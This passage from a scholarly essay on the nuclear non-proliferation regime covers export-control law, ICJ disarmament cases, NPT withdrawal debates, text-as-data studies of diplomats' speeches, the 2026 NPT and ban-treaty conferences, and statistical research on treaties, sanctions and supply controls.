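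The sponsors probably had the stronger legal argument, because the Charter gives the Council wide discretion over what counts as a threat and how to respond. That seems to have mattered little to India's compliance, since India has done much of what the Council required without conceding that the Council had the power to require it. In his letter, Nambiar supported the draft in general but warned that India would not accept outside norms that were contrary to its national interests or infringed its sovereignty. India passed its own law on weapons of mass destruction the following year. In November 2022, when it held an elected seat on the Council, it joined the 15–0 vote to extend the resolution's oversight committee for ten years, the South China Morning Post reported.

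### Supplier guidelines and re-export rules

The supplier groups' guidelines are not treaties, because their members never meant them to create obligations under international law. A member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that sells against the guidelines breaks a political commitment to the other members, but it acts illegally only if it also breaches the NPT, a Security Council decision or its own laws. The guidelines place no duty on countries outside the group. Members may refuse to sell to those countries because of the guidelines, and states are generally free to refuse trade unless they have promised otherwise.

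Resolution 1540 brings the supplier groups' control lists closer to law. It requires controls on "related materials", which it defines partly as goods covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", a phrase that includes the supplier groups. A country outside a group may therefore have a legal duty whose content the group helped to write. The extent of this duty is unclear, because the controls need only be "appropriate" and the Council merely called on states to draw up control lists "when necessary".

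National export law binds companies, and it can still apply after goods have left the country. Under a re-export rule, a foreign buyer needs a licence from the original exporting country before reselling the goods. American law is especially broad. It covers American-made goods wherever they are, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value but 10% for a few embargoed destinations. It also covers some products with no American parts, if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. US controls on advanced chips rely heavily on this provision.

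Suppose a German firm builds a machine worth €1 million, containing €300,000 of American components that need a licence for the buyer's country. The firm must get permission from the American government as well as the German one, because the American share is above 25%. If it cuts that share to €200,000, the 25% rule no longer applies, but the firm may still need an American licence because of the technology it used.

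American export controls can apply to a foreign firm that uses American components even if neither the firm nor its government agreed to them. Washington can fine a firm that disobeys or cut it off from American suppliers, and most large manufacturers can't risk that. Whether international law permits such controls is disputed, because states ordinarily regulate their own territory and nationals, not foreign firms that use their components. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Britain ordered firms to honour their contracts. The administration dropped the measure within months. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to obey certain American sanctions laws, though a company that needs the American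 market may obey them anyway.

### Suing over disarmament

States without nuclear weapons have also tried to use the law against the nuclear-armed states. The General Assembly asked the World Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever permitted. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court found by 11 votes to 3 that neither treaties nor custom comprehensively banned their use. It held only by the president's casting vote that their use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, and it could not decide whether use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Christopher Ford, a former US official, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the Court declared use lawful in that case, which overstates what it said.

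The judges unanimously found an obligation to pursue negotiations in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to nuclear disarmament. This reading of Article VI is more demanding than the nuclear-weapon states prefer, because endless talks would not satisfy it. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the Court set no deadline. It also left unclear whether the duty extends to states outside the NPT.

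In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment from the International Court of Justice by filing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not agree to appear. The case against Britain rested on the duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI of the NPT. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that the same duty had become customary law.

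In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering whether any respondent had broken the duty. It can hear a case only if a dispute already exists, and it held that this required each respondent to have been aware, or to have been unable to be unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had relied mainly on general statements at international meetings, including one in Mexico in February 2014 that accused all nuclear-armed states of failing to meet their obligations. The majority thought this too vague to make any one of them aware of a dispute over its own conduct. The judges split 9–7 on this point in two of the cases and 8–8 in the British case, which the president's casting vote decided. The problem seemed easy to fix with a diplomatic note and a new claim, but in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's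 jurisdiction to exclude nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part.

### Leaving the treaty

A member that has lost hope of enforcing Article VI can leave the treaty. Under Article X (UNODA text), the departing state itself "decides" whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The events must relate to the subject of the treaty, and the state must describe them to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has to approve its reasons. Leaving does not excuse earlier violations, and the Council can still treat the departure as a threat to peace.

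Ford describes a proposal by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Goldschmidt accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave the treaty, but he wants to make leaving less attractive. He proposes that the UN Security Council decide in advance to keep sensitive nuclear plants under inspection after a state withdraws. So far, the Council has only "urged" suppliers, in a non-binding 2009 resolution, to make permanent safeguards a condition of sale. According to Ford, many non-aligned governments oppose any new obstacle to leaving, even one aimed only at violators, because it would bind them more tightly to a treaty they consider unjust.

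Pretorius and Sauer think that leaving the NPT could be legitimate, and even useful. They raised the idea in *Is it time to ditch the NPT?* (2019), and in a later article they judge it by three tests taken from the political theorist David Beetham: whether an act is legal, whether shared beliefs justify it, and what consent it expresses or withdraws. They find exit legal under Article X, or possibly as a response to a serious breach of Article VI. They find it justified because the nuclear-weapon states have not delivered the disarmament that others expected, and because repeated protests inside the treaty have failed. On consent, they argue that each year a state remains a member, it supports the five nuclear-weapon states' claim that they may keep their weapons.

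Pretorius and Sauer have in mind a group of states that would leave the NPT together in protest. These states would be in good standing with inspectors and already bound by the ban treaty or by a regional nuclear-free zone. Because the group would still renounce nuclear weapons, Pretorius and Sauer expect the stigma to fall on the nuclear-armed states. They suggest moving the group's safeguards agreements to the ban treaty, which they hope would eventually replace the NPT.

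States that would leave the NPT over slow disarmament have a weak legal case in one respect, because Article X requires "extraordinary events" and disarmament has been slow for half a century. The treaty's history offers them some support. Negotiators saw the exit clause partly as a way to press the nuclear powers to disarm, and the United States conceded that members should be able to end the treaty if its wider purposes failed.

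Critics focus more on the consequences of leaving the treaty. Sergio Duarte, the president of Pugwash, a disarmament organisation founded by scientists, answered the 2019 article in *Ditch the Bomb, not the NPT*. He argued that states which left would lose their only legal hold on the nuclear powers, the commitment in Article VI, and that the treaty's collapse could lead more states to acquire the bomb. Harries (2021), in *Response*, called it reckless to attack one of the few remaining foundations of arms control. Ford, who was not answering Pretorius and Sauer directly, would let a state facing conquest leave, but lists complaints of unfairness among the motives for leaving that should be deterred.

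Pretorius and Sauer reply that the loss of leverage Duarte fears must be weighed against the legitimacy that members unintentionally give the nuclear powers' arsenals by staying in the NPT. They also expect most states without nuclear weapons to remain unarmed outside it. That is probably right, but proliferation depends on the few states that want a bomb, and Pretorius and Sauer themselves expect a principled mass exit to make withdrawal easier for others. A government with a weapons programme could then leave alongside states that left on principle. Pretorius and Sauer accept that some states might arm after leaving, but attribute this to the NPT's loss of legitimacy rather than to the exit. They also acknowledge that formal withdrawal has little official support.

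## What governments and publics say: speeches, conferences and surveys

Few governments want to leave the NPT, but many criticise it. The Non-Aligned Movement objects as a bloc to the treaty's inequality, and most UN members voted in 2017 to ban nuclear weapons for everyone. These positions show that the sense of injustice is widespread, but not how strongly any one government feels it or whether governments that complain more later comply less. Researchers have measured the complaints by counting words in diplomats' speeches, but have made much less progress linking them to conduct.

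### Counting words

Finke and Risse (2024), in *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, analysed all 13,773 speeches that governments made between 1993 and 2019 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. They used Wordfish, an algorithm that places speakers on a scale by comparing how often they use each word. Wordfish assumes that the expected number of times speaker *i* uses word *j* is

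exp(α<sub>i</sub> + ψ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here α allows for how much the speaker says overall and ψ for how common the word is. The speaker's position on the scale is θ, and β measures how sharply the word separates speakers at one end of the scale from those at the other. The program looks for the values that best fit the word counts.

Suppose two states give speeches of equal length, and one has a position of +1 and the other of −1. If "discrimination" has a β of 1, the model expects the state at +1 to use the word e², or about 7.4, times as often. A word that both use equally, perhaps "treaty", has a β near zero and barely affects the result. (These values are invented for illustration.)

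Wordfish produces a scale without a label, so the researchers have to infer its meaning from the words at each end. Finke and Risse first sorted the vocabulary into eight topics, then ran Wordfish 1,000 times per topic on different samples of words and averaged the results. On nuclear weapons, one end of the scale had word stems such as "discrimin", "imbal" and "inalien", along with "double" and "failure". The other end had terms for verification and for agreements between Washington and Moscow, and stems such as "realist" and "pragmat". The permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were at this second end. The critics at the first end included many Middle Eastern states, but also Vietnam and Venezuela.

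The main nuclear argument at the UN is therefore partly about unfairness. However, the method can't place governments that stay silent. Finke and Risse combined each country's speeches for a year into one observation. This gave them 3,117 observations, about three-fifths of what they would have had if every UN member had spoken every year.

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested a common prediction that the treaty will unravel because states with and without nuclear weapons are drifting apart. They treated countries' statements at NPT review conferences as manifestos and used Wordfish to place them on a scale from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence of growing divergence.

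This result is compatible with the sharp division that Finke and Risse found, because a gap can be wide without growing. Wordfish also measures emphasis better than anger. A government that devotes the same share of its speech to disarmament every five years, in similar words, gets a similar score even if it has lost patience. Barnum and Lo published before the 2022 and 2026 conferences. Still, their finding makes it harder to blame the regime's troubles on steadily growing resentment. Review conferences reached agreement in 2000 and 2010 but failed in 2005 and 2015. If the distance between the two groups stayed about the same throughout, something else must explain why some conferences succeeded.

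### From complaint to conduct

Harald Müller's group at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) set out to link complaints directly to compliance. In *Justice and Compliance Behaviour*, Fey, Melamud and Müller proposed using content analysis to measure how prominent claims about justice are in debates among a regime's members, then identifying cases of non-compliance and rating their severity. They used selected NPT examples to illustrate how such claims can lead to conflict within the regime, then to non-compliance and eventually to a serious crisis.

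PRIF's *Justice and Compliance* describes a project that was to examine whether states comply better with rules whose negotiators had taken claims about justice into account. It was to cover arms control, UN sanctions, human rights and counter-terrorism. The only publication PRIF lists from the project is a case study of West Germany, *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior* (Fey, Melamud and Müller, 2014), which traces how a member's sense of injustice led to "contested compliance" and conflict within the regime. The case study is some evidence that grievances can affect conduct. But examples chosen to illustrate how complaints lead to violations can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the states that complained and complied.

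A rough count suggests that few states that resent the non-proliferation rules break them. The IAEA's board has found six NPT members in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All except Romania belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which complains that the rules are unfair, but those five are only about 4% of its roughly 120 members. Membership is a crude measure of resentment, and members also generally lack a nuclear-armed ally, which may be a likelier reason than resentment for wanting a bomb.

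Müller's own argument in the 2013 Hiroshima Report concerned effects of perceived unfairness that are subtler than cheating. Western governments once disagreed over American export controls and demands for stricter inspection, and he credits them with working through that dispute to produce the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Additional Protocol. He attributes the deadlock with the non-aligned states over a compulsory Additional Protocol to a much wider "justice gap" than the one among Western states. The Western states were also mostly allies with similar industries to protect, so the justice gap may not be the whole explanation. He added that resentment over disarmament destroys solidarity among members, leaving them divided when one breaks the rules and they most need to act together. On this view, a resentful state still complies with the rules but won't help enforce them against others.

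### Three failed conferences

The 2026 review conference partly tests Müller's claim, because a member accused of violations was at its centre. It ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Agreement requires consensus, so a single state can prevent it. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, as Flatoff and Kimball recount. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

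In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was in brackets in the final draft, which meant that delegations had not agreed on it. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran also blocked a fallback decision on improving the review process.

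This fits Müller's prediction only loosely. The members failed to unite against a state accused of violations, and the Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents, which the United States protested. But Gulf Arab states, which belong to the movement, argued sharply with Iran. Iran's most powerful supporter was Russia, one of the five states that the treaty favours. In 2015 and 2022, the objecting state was also a nuclear-weapon state. Resentment of the treaty's inequality was not the immediate cause of any of the three failures.

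States without nuclear weapons had good reason to object to the 2026 draft. According to a United Nations summary, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version no longer included criticism of the modernisation of arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, or the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February. The states without nuclear weapons did save a passage supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, despite American opposition.

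Most of them were still willing to accept the weakened text. Emmanuelle Maitre reports in the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) that the non-aligned states and the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that campaigns for disarmament, made significant concessions. Afterwards the coalition, which includes Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not shown the same flexibility. Yet the Non-Aligned Movement joined the European Union in reaffirming the NPT as a "cornerstone" of international security, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes*.

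This restraint is better evidence of the governments' attitudes to the treaty than their speeches are. Any of them could have refused the draft over disarmament without breaking a rule or risking sanctions, and most chose not to. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the document would have created few firm obligations and some delegations may have expected it to fail anyway. But a government that wanted the treaty to collapse is unlikely to have spent four weeks making concessions to save a conference.

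Disappointed states may lose interest in the treaty before they violate it. Maitre notes that delegations were smaller and less senior than usual, and that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance" even without further withdrawals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they ignored their own obligations, they should not assume others would uphold theirs, although most of the others have done so to date.

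### The ban treaty as protest

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gives the complaint a legal form. It grew out of a campaign in the 2010s to draw attention to the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. After the 2015 NPT conference failed, many governments in the campaign decided to seek a ban. More than 130 states joined the 2017 negotiations, but the nuclear-armed states and all their allies except the Netherlands stayed away. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

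The ban treaty's members are protesting against the NPT's inequality while complying with the NPT. The ban treaty gives no member special rights, and its Article 3 requires members without nuclear weapons to maintain at least their existing IAEA safeguards. In the earlier worked example, resentment could push a state towards breaking the rule. These states have instead protested by promising a second time not to build nuclear weapons, which suggests that they object to the exemption for five countries rather than to the restraint asked of them.

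The promise required little change from most of them. Many already belonged to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Latin America's dates from 1967, before the NPT. Support is lower where joining would require more change. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 33 of 47 European states as opposed, three-quarters of all opposed states worldwide, and most of these countries rely on American nuclear protection. Many states that voted for the treaty have not joined it. Nine years after 122 states voted in favour, 75 are parties and another 26 have signed but not ratified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

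The members also differ in what they are protesting about. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* used Wordfish to place governments' statements at the treaty's 2022 and 2023 meetings on a scale. States at one end discussed disarmament in the traditional way, as a security problem, while those at the other stressed humanitarian harm and emancipation. Membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, particularly in Latin America or Africa, had a statistically significant effect on a state's position on the scale. The paper concludes that the parties are not a single bloc, so it would be a mistake to count all 75 as protesting against the same injustice.

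Not all of the treaty's parties campaign for it. The Loop's *Empowering nuclear disarmament discourse* found that only 39 of the 69 parties at the time delivered their own statements on the subject in the First Committee in October 2023. All 39 except Uruguay mentioned the treaty.

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Another 46 countries came as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Japan and the members of NATO also declined to observe, the Japanese agency Jiji Press reported in *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Unlike the NPT's members in May, the parties agreed on a declaration, which called nuclear deterrence a mistaken concept that threatens everyone's survival. They set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. They also affirmed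 that their treaty complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Pretorius and Sauer hope it might one day replace the NPT, but that is not the parties' stated policy.

Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. She cited a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law, both of which came within days of the conference. The timing is at most suggestive, and neither measure reduces the number of warheads.

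### Sincere complaints, bargaining and excuses

A government that calls the NPT unfair may believe it, may want something in return for dropping the subject, or may need a justification for what it already plans to do, and it can use the same words in each case. At the close of the 2026 conference, Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. Many governments with no record of violations say much the same. Iran's charge could be sincere and legally arguable, but it also drew attention away from the IAEA's findings against Iran.

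Bargaining is harder to detect because a good negotiator's complaints sound sincere. According to the South African Government, South Africa told the same conference that modernising arsenals contradicts the commitment to good-faith negotiation and risks creating the conditions for proliferation. This may be an honest forecast, but it is also useful in a negotiation because it makes ignoring disarmament look riskier without South Africa having to threaten anything.

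Some patterns would help separate the motives. A government that complains to bargain should complain less once it gets the reactor or trade privilege it wanted. One that uses the complaint as an excuse should complain more after inspectors find something. A sincere government should keep complaining even when it loses money or an ally's goodwill by doing so, and should criticise friends as well as rivals. A non-aligned government, for example, would be more credible if it criticised India's arsenal as readily as America's. Researchers can use word counts to test for these patterns only if they match the counts with what each state wanted and did at the time.

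Praise for the NPT calls for the same caution. Any government can call the treaty a cornerstone, and one with a secret weapons programme would have every reason to do so. Silence is ambiguous too, since a small delegation may lack the staff to write a speech, and a government that depends on a patron may not want to offend it.

### What surveys can add

People answering anonymous surveys have less reason to posture than diplomats giving speeches. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* summarises three academic studies of public attitudes to the ban treaty. Herzog and colleagues (2021) in the United States and Onderco and colleagues (2021) in the Netherlands found that the public was divided and often not eager to join immediately. In Japan, Baron and colleagues (2020) found strong support, which barely changed when people were given arguments against joining.

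All three studies concern the citizens of a nuclear-armed state or its allies, and none tests officials in a state that rejects the NPT as unfair. They also measure support for the ban treaty, which is a different question from whether the NPT is fair. A Dutch voter might think the NPT unjust and still oppose the ban treaty because it would conflict with NATO membership. The Japanese result shows that public belief can be a poor guide to state behaviour, since Japan's government has not joined the ban treaty and didn't send an observer to the 2026 conference.

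Officials' beliefs would be more informative, and surveys can measure them. Finke and Risse cite a 2010 study by Efrat that asked government officials how far they supported regulating the trade in small arms. Researchers could run a similar survey of officials at foreign ministries and nuclear regulators in Egypt, Brazil or Indonesia. Half the officials, chosen at random, would first read about the exemption that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India, and the rest would read something neutral. All would then say whether their country should accept stricter inspections. If those who read about the exemption were less willing, the random assignment would make that evidence that unfairness itself reduces cooperation.

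Such a survey would need to be fairly large. With 200 officials in each half and opinion about evenly split, a difference of less than ten percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and few countries have 400 officials who work on nuclear policy. Pooling several countries would enlarge the sample, but officials who suspected that their answers might leak would still have the same reasons to posture as they do in New York.

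## Statistical studies of treaties, sanctions and supply controls

Statistical studies of proliferation examine what governments did rather than what people said in speeches and surveys. Most treat each country in each year as one observation, record whether it had a nuclear weapons programme, and look for conditions that make a programme more or less likely. Researchers have learned a fair amount about treaties and sanctions this way, but much less about fairness.

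### Does NPT membership make a difference?

Studies comparing NPT members with non-members disagree about whether the treaty restrains its members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from CSIS, a policy institute in Washington, reports a count of 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

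The main difficulty is a selection effect, which arises when states join a treaty because they already meant to do what it requires. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted by them. All 80 join the treaty, and so do 10 of the tempted states. Suppose also that each tempted state has a 40% chance of starting a weapons programme whether or not it joins. The 90 members will then have about four programmes, a rate of about 4%, and the 10 non-members will also have about four, a rate of 40%. The treaty appears to prevent about nine-tenths of proliferation, although it prevents none in this example.

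Governments join the treaty for different reasons. CSIS describes some that never wanted a bomb and join gladly, and others that wanted one but join because of pressure from allies or the offer of nuclear technology. A government may also inherit membership from its predecessor and find that leaving would reveal its intentions. The treaty restrains only governments that want a bomb, and they have good reason to pretend they don't.

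Way and Sasikumar concluded in 2007 that states facing security threats were unlikely to sign the NPT and that states needing energy were likely to. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation argues that this doesn't match the history of several advanced nuclear states, and that the result depends largely on including every country in the world. If Way and Sasikumar are even roughly right, though, many NPT members would have been unlikely to seek the bomb even without the treaty.

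In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove the selection effect by comparing NPT members with similar non-members. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then matched country-years that were very similar on this estimate and other variables but differed in membership. In the invented example, they would set aside the 80 uninterested states and compare the 10 tempted members with the 10 tempted non-members. Each group has four programmes, so the treaty's apparent effect would disappear. In the real data, an effect remained after matching. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

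Matching removes the selection effect only if researchers can tell which states are tempted. Suppose that the 10 members in the example look tempted, because they have hostile neighbours and good engineers, but five of them have privately decided against the bomb. The other five will have two programmes, against four among the non-members, so a treaty that has no effect will seem to halve the risk. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they can't fully measure what governments want, but their tests suggest that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

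The treaty probably restrains some states, though perhaps by less than the nearly sixfold difference implies. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports supporters' arguments that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing, which gives states more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics helps hold governments to it. Neither explanation requires a government to think the treaty is fair. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is an average over all members, so it doesn't show whether the treaty has a weaker effect on those that resent it.

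### Cheating by other members

In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied would do so only if their neighbours did too. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, cites this survey and tests whether NPT members still think that way. His data cover members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states, and he counts a member as violating the treaty in any year it had a weapons programme. He asks whether programmes are more likely when the number of violators has risen over the previous three years.

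Kaplow's estimates imply that each additional violator roughly doubles the odds that a given member has a nuclear weapons programme, so a 1% chance would become about 2%. The result holds when he allows for wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals, alliances and type of government. It appears only once about a quarter of members have accepted full inspections. Kaplow's explanation is that governments learn little from a clean record if nobody has been checking.

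The evidence in this study is weaker than its thousands of country-years suggest. The trend in violations has the same value for every country in a given year, so Kaplow has only about 40 yearly figures to compare. A state's own new programme also seems to count towards the total that is supposed to predict it, which would automatically create some correlation. He restates the finding in a later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), and supports it with evidence from Japan's internal debates. One Japanese defence study, in 1994–95, advised against nuclear weapons partly because a breakdown of the regime would harm Japan.

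According to Jeffrey Knopf's summary of the book, Kaplow also finds that the NPT has slowed proliferation, that states have punished violators inconsistently, and that the treaty has helped members acquire the technical means to build a bomb later. All of this concerns how far members can rely on one another. Kaplow says explicitly that he does not mean fairness when he writes about reciprocity, and he treats the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a separate matter.

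### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller attributes much of this decline to the United States. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the US government began to impose sanctions regularly on states with weapons programmes.

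Miller attributes the poor reputation of sanctions to another selection effect. Suppose that 20 states are tempted by the bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 14 of them. The other six go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives in. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of one in six, although the policy has stopped 15 of the 20 states. The six were always going to be the hardest to stop. They had little to lose from a break with Washington, wanted the bomb enough to accept the loss, or didn't believe the threat.

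Miller's data fit this account. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), the thesis behind the article, finds that once the sanctions policy was in place, countries that relied on the United States were less likely to seek the bomb, but that sanctions mostly failed when imposed. His case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan suggest that a threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way only if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it started. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to a state that misjudged p and changes course when the United States corrects the mistake.

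The effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because NPT membership was growing in the same years and the main nuclear exporters had begun to coordinate their controls. The size of the decline also depends on the dataset. Kaplow's data list Iran, North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia as starting or resuming programmes in the 1980s, and Syria as starting one in 2001. By that count, the rate fell from about one new programme every two years to one every six, which is a large drop but smaller than the one in the Brown profile.

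In Kaplow's data, members that had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were more likely to have a weapons programme, other things being equal. This gives little support to the idea that states dependent on Washington held back from seeking weapons because they felt safe under its protection, though a few unusual cases may account for the result. Reviewers have mostly accepted Miller's argument. In a roundtable that the scholarly forum ISSF published on his later book, Julia Macdonald called his emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported.

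Later research has concentrated on what makes a state give in. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught with a weapons programme is more likely to comply if it can deny it ever had one. Much nuclear equipment has civilian uses, so the government can stop the suspicious work, insist it was always peaceful, and avoid looking weak at home. If Pauly is right, enforcers who demand a confession as well as compliance may get neither. This could matter most for governments that have told their publics the rules are unjust.

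Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, recommended changes to keep sanctions a viable tool. These included giving a state prompt and meaningful relief once it makes a bargain, and putting non-proliferation ahead of Washington's other disputes with it. A state has no reason to comply if the penalty continues whatever it does.

Statistical work also supports part of the complaint about selective enforcement. Kaplow estimated states' attitudes to non-proliferation from the agreements they had joined, using a model like those political scientists use to estimate legislators' positions from their votes. Which agreements a state had joined significantly affected whether others would pursue costly enforcement if it sought nuclear weapons. So punishment does depend on who the violator is, although a record of joining treaties is a more defensible reason for leniency than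 friendship with a great power.

### Disarmament and the behaviour of others

If slow disarmament makes other states less cooperative, American cuts should make them more cooperative. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested this by comparing the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with other states' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, their sensitive nuclear assistance to states without the bomb, and votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of these, and concluded that security, economic and political factors left little for American nuclear posture to explain. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had already found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures affect the spread of weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation* argues from history that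 proliferation problems had grown worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals were plummeting.

Kroenig's result is weaker evidence than the length of the period suggests. The American arsenal grew until the late 1960s and then shrank, so he is comparing proliferation with little more than one long rise and one long fall, during which much else changed. The number of warheads may also be the wrong measure. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf agrees with Tannenwald that states without nuclear weapons care less about totals than about intentions. A state that holds this view would not be much impressed by a cut from 10,000 warheads to 5,000.

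Most of the sceptics Knopf answers say that states seek the bomb for reasons unrelated to disarmament, such as a regional rival. Some expect disarmament to make proliferation worse, because allies that lost confidence in American protection might want their own weapons. Knopf replies that the regional rival may itself be a nuclear-weapon state, as China is for India, so the first argument can't hold everywhere. On the second, his own research suggests that allies judge security guarantees less by the size of the American arsenal than by the quality of their relations with Washington.

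*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though they would not solve all the regime's problems. In the policy brief, Knopf calls the likely effect modest. Like Müller, he expects it to come mainly from concerns about fairness. Governments that feel cheated may refuse new duties or decline to help punish a violator, even when doing so harms their own interests. Knopf infers this from research on how people react to unequal treatment and has not tested it on states.

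An American commission took a similar view in 2009. It doubted that unilateral cuts would have any positive impact on "countries like North Korea and Iran", but warned that other nations might withhold support for non-proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further steps (quoted in Reif 2013). These positions are compatible with most of Kroenig's findings, because he mainly tested whether states seek or spread the bomb, whereas Knopf is concerned with whether they help to stop others. There is reasonably good evidence that disarmament has little effect on weapons programmes. Researchers have studied its effect on cooperation much less, and Security Council votes are a poor guide to it because only 15 states vote at a time.

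### Export controls and what they can deny

*Complying by Denying* (2011), by Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early and two co-authors, examines why some states adopt export controls against the spread of weapons and others do not. A government may have little interest in controls because it sells few relevant goods or sees no threat, or it may lack the lawyers, customs officers and money to run them. The study found that capacity explained adoption better than interest did, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But the two are hard to separate, because rich states with capable officials also tend to have exporters that want access to foreign technology. Adopting controls also does not show that a state enforces them.

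Even well-run controls may not stop a determined state from getting what it needs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp reviewed the history of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb, in 20 countries. Many had developed basic machines with small teams and little foreign help. He concluded that controls on technology offer less protection than governments assume, and that motives matter more. Selection again weakens the evidence, because the review covers countries that tried to build centrifuges and would miss any that gave up the idea because they couldn't buy the parts. Building a few working machines is also much easier than running thousands.

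Openly supplying nuclear technology may be less dangerous than it looks. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian programme gives a state useful skills, but also attracts scrutiny and leaves it with more to lose from sanctions. Kaplow's figures suggest more reason for concern about the most sensitive assistance, which relates to the nuclear fuel cycle. Each additional IAEA project of this kind was associated with 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of a weapons programme, although a government planning a bomb would have good reason to request such projects.

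If Kemp is right, many states that could build a bomb have chosen not to, which makes their motives more important. But fear of sanctions and confidence in neighbours are also motives, and the statistical evidence for both is better than the evidence that states comply because they see the rules as legitimate.

### Fair procedure at the negotiating table

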